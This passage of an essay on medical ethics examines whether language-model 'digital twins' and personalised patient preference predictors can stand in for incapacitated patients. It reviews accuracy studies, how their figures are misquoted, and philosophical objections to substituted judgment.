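An unclear boundary matters less when every reasonable standard gives the same answer. Suppose one interpretation of Nora puts her independence first and another puts being there for her children first. Both imply that she would accept a ventilator for a week if she were likely to recover fully, and that she would refuse one if she were permanently unconscious, since it would not let her live independently or be there for her children. They conflict if a stroke leaves her awake and dependent while the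 children are still at home. If nothing else about her favours one interpretation, her values give her doctors an answer in the first two cases but not in the third.

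## Prediction: what computer models of individual people have shown

Instead of choosing between interpretations of Nora, her doctors might hope to have a computer predict what she would answer if asked. A *digital twin* is a model built from one person's data to predict that person's answers or choices. Most recent twins are language models given someone's interviews or survey answers and instructed to reply as that person would.

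### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they revised in 2026 with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story, family, work and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

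In the 2026 version, the model predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions that the researchers had kept out of its input.

| Source of the predicted answer | Agreement with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
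| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were hardly more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interviews helped much more, partly because they stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, so the model can get that answer right without knowing anything about her values.

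The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the games, which tested things such as how people share money and whether they cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The twins leaned towards whatever would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A twin of Nora built from her Sunday lunches might similarly predict that she closes the video app at eleven.

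Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations. They collected the data before founding it and revised the study afterwards.

### The 85 per cent figure

People often quote the study as showing that twins are 85 per cent accurate. That figure comes from the earlier version, and it is a ratio: the share of answers the twins got right, divided by the share people repeated two weeks later. The current equivalent is 92 per cent, but simply giving everyone the commonest answer already yields 75 per cent:

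Interview and survey answers: 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%

Commonest answer: 59.3 / 79.5 = 75%

It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between the commonest answer and people's own consistency the twins close:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

By this measure, the twins given only demographic facts close 5 per cent of the gap.

The ratio also rests on the assumption that retest agreement is the best possible score, which may be wrong. With two options per question, people who gave their usual answer 88 per cent of the time would repeat themselves on only about 79 per cent of retests, while a twin that always gave their usual answer would be right 88 per cent of the time. But if the inconsistency came from people who hold no view and pick at random, no twin could beat retest agreement in the long run. A twin that clearly beat retest agreement would therefore be evidence of steady views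 beneath people's inconsistent answers. None of the models did so, and the most accurate, which the researchers had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2 per cent.

### Telling one person from another

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over about two and a half hours in total. They used most of each person's answers to build a computer model, or twin, of that person. They then tested how well the twins predicted the remaining answers, which came from classic experiments on judgment and a study of purchases. Close answers could earn partial credit. The twins scored 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people answering the same questions again and 59.2 per cent for random guessing.

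*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Twins given all of a person's data scored 74.8 per cent, twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent. Within single outcomes, the answers of twins with all the data correlated with people's at only .20 on average, and so accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation for twins with only demographic facts was .15.

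Two sets of predictions can be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and twins given full data might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the answers from the twins with full data show which person feels less in control.

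Correlations calculated across questions for each person, as in the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, can also make twins look better than they are. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, people averaged 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. A twin that gave everyone the average scores would reproduce the highs and lows of many people's profiles without distinguishing any person from another. In the current version of Park and colleagues' study, predictions from demographic facts correlated with personality scores at .73, although their average error was no smaller than that from giving everyone the sample's average.

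The newer twins seem to distinguish individuals better, at least on the General Social Survey. Twins with interviews and survey answers gave the same answer as their own person on 73 per cent of questions, and the same answer as a model with no information about the person on 64 per cent. For twins with only demographic facts, the figures were 61 and 75 per cent. The model may be better, or the questions may be easier, since the survey covers much the same subjects as the interviews, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement, so the questions probably explain part of the difference.

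Some of the twins' errors were consistently in one direction. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of killing them, to prevent a flu that kills 10 per cent of those affected. About 45 per cent of people refused, but only 4 per cent of twins did. The researchers suggest testing whether twins' answers show more trust in the medical profession than people's do. If so, a twin used to answer for a patient might accept treatments the patient would have refused.

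### Speaking for patients

When a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors often ask relatives to choose as she would have chosen, which is known as *substituted judgment*. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which relatives predicted patients' answers to hypothetical treatment choices, and found that relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing relatives' judgment with a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people with similar demographics want. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on those of people like her.

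Rid, Wendler and others then proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the proposal's critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They cite a prototype by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, built with somewhat different methods, that had an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is less than three points better than relatives, a gap that means little because the figures come from different people answering different questions.

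Earp and colleagues also write that a twin with something like 85 per cent accuracy would do much better than most relatives. They take that figure from Park and colleagues' interview study, where it is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. The 68 per cent figure for relatives is the share of answers they got right. The comparable figure for twins built from interviews is 69.4 per cent in the current version of Park and colleagues' paper, and it concerns survey questions, not medical treatment.

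Other tests in medicine are small or hard to assess. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted 70.5 per cent of the treatment choices of synthetic patients built from real choice data. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but does not give the number of participants or the rate of agreement expected from guessing.

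Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has died, and illness may have changed what a recovered patient wants. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still make decisions, and comparing the results with relatives' predictions. Where possible, they would also use answers that people gave shortly before losing capacity or after regaining it.

This test doesn't quite measure what Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient would have refused an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles, they think the P4 should still recommend the drug. But a study that scored predictions against her actual answers would count that recommendation as an error,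 and a P4 that reproduced her phobia would score better.

### Retrieving what the patient said

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 is no use whether or not the patient's messages and records reveal her wishes. If they do, her family and doctors should look at them directly, because training a model on them discards details such as when she wrote something and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population but still sound like her.

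Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. It would search a patient's messages, posts and records for relevant passages, sort them into those for and against a treatment, and show them word for word with their dates and contexts. For Nora, it might show the living will she wrote at 39 beside a recent message to her sister. A P4 might reduce both to one confident sentence and hide the conflict between them.

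In an example from Earp and colleagues, the P4 cites an email in which a man called John said, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. This output is useful, but a retriever could also provide it. Many patients leave nothing so direct. A model could still find a pattern that a retriever would miss, because hundreds of small remarks about pain, religion and hospital visits might together point one way, even if no single remark would persuade anyone and no relative has time to read them all.

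Marchegiani could reply that the model would be relying on what is generally true of people who make such remarks, which was the objection to the first predictor. But relatives rely on general knowledge too. If Nora's sister recalls how much Nora hates being helped into her coat and concludes that Nora would hate being fed, the sister is using what she knows about people in general. So if the objection rules out a P4, it also rules out much of what relatives do.

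Marchegiani also doubts that Park and colleagues' study supports a P4, because their twins were given the interview each time they answered, while a P4 would be trained on the patient's data. She expects training to work less well. In the 2026 version, training improved one model from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent when it was given the same interviews and survey answers with and without training. But the model was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting, so the improvement doesn't show that training on one patient's messages would work.

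### Patients with no answer to predict

In 2014 the psychiatrist Scott Kim argued that a sizable minority of people may have no preferences about future treatment to predict. He also pointed out that people's preferences about future medical decisions are only 60 to 80 per cent reliable, and that many people would rather trust their relatives' judgment than control those decisions themselves.

A predictor could report a probability instead of a verdict. But if it gives a 50 per cent chance that Nora would refuse a ventilator, her doctors cannot tell whether it lacks information about her or whether she had no settled preference. In reply to a related worry, that people predict their own future preferences badly, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should be compared with the available alternatives. This is a fair way to choose between a P4 and a sister who must guess. It doesn't help with a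 patient who had no view and wanted her husband to decide, because respecting her wishes means asking him.

Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen raised a different problem in 2007. What a patient would have decided if she were competent depends on how competent we imagine her to be. Nora might refuse the ventilator if she understood her condition but was terrified by it, and accept it if she understood it and was calm. The instruction to decide as she would have decided does not specify which of these two states to imagine her in.

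Yujin Nagasawa used the metaphysics of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, to argue that substituted judgment fails to settle some real cases. On a widely held theory developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis,

"If she were competent, she would refuse" is true ⇔ she refuses in all the closest possible situations in which she is competent

Suppose Nora is unconscious after a stroke. In one close possibility, she wakes for an hour and learns what has happened. In another, doctors describe the stroke to her the day before it happens. If she refuses treatment in the first and accepts it in the second, and neither possibility is closer to what actually happened, then neither "she would refuse" nor "she would accept" is true.

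Earp and colleagues describe the difficulty as a lack of knowledge, because nobody can be sure what the patient would have wanted when no record settles the question. Nagasawa's argument goes further, since no record could reveal an answer that doesn't exist. Doctors could often avoid this problem by specifying the imagined situation in advance, for example by asking what she would have said, fully informed, the week before the stroke. But asking what she would have said at 39 might give the opposite answer, and choosing between the dates raises the same question about earlier and later selves as Margo's directive.

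Earp and colleagues prefer to aim at the person's deeper values instead, which avoids having to specify the imagined conversation. This works well for the patient who fears needles, since almost any reasonable account of her values would support using the drug. It doesn't help if one good interpretation of Nora puts her independence first and another puts her children first.

### From answers to values

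A twin that predicted every answer Nora gives might still not reveal what she values. A perfect twin of Felix would order dessert every night and regret it every morning, which would not show whether he values dessert or his health more. A twin can also be right for reasons unrelated to the person. It would probably be correct to predict that Nora would accept a week on a ventilator if she would then recover fully, but so would nearly everyone.

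A better test would use cases in which different accounts of a person lead to different answers. For example, Nora's two life stories suggest different answers about a stroke at 62 that would force her children to give up their jobs to care for her. Researchers could record the twin's prediction, ask Nora, and then change one detail, such as having paid carers look after her instead. If the twin's predictions changed when her answers did, across many such details, it would probably have captured something she cares about. The money games and Peng and colleagues' new studies come closest to this, because they put people in situations unlike those in the twins' data. Twins have done poorly in both.

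A twin can predict someone's behaviour poorly without being wrong about their values, since people also act against their values and make mistakes. In one of Toubia and colleagues' guessing tasks, every twin chose the strategy most likely to win, but only about 30 per cent of people did. Most of the others would presumably accept the correction if someone explained it. The people who refused the vaccine might not accept a correction. Some may have misjudged the odds, but others may think it worse to die from an injection they chose than from an illness. A twin that accepted the vaccine for someone who thinks this would be replacing her values with different ones.

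The easiest way to find out is to show people their twins' answers while they can still object. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a system that asks people about resuscitation in different scenarios, such as living with incurable cancer or being bedbound after chemotherapy. It uses their responses in later rounds and shows the reasoning behind its suggestions. NUS Medicine designs its P4 to track how a person's priorities change with the situation and to point out tensions between them. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could fill in an advance directive for the person to approve or edit. Nora would do better to write her own answers before seeing the twin's, since many patients left a pre-ticked box unchanged.
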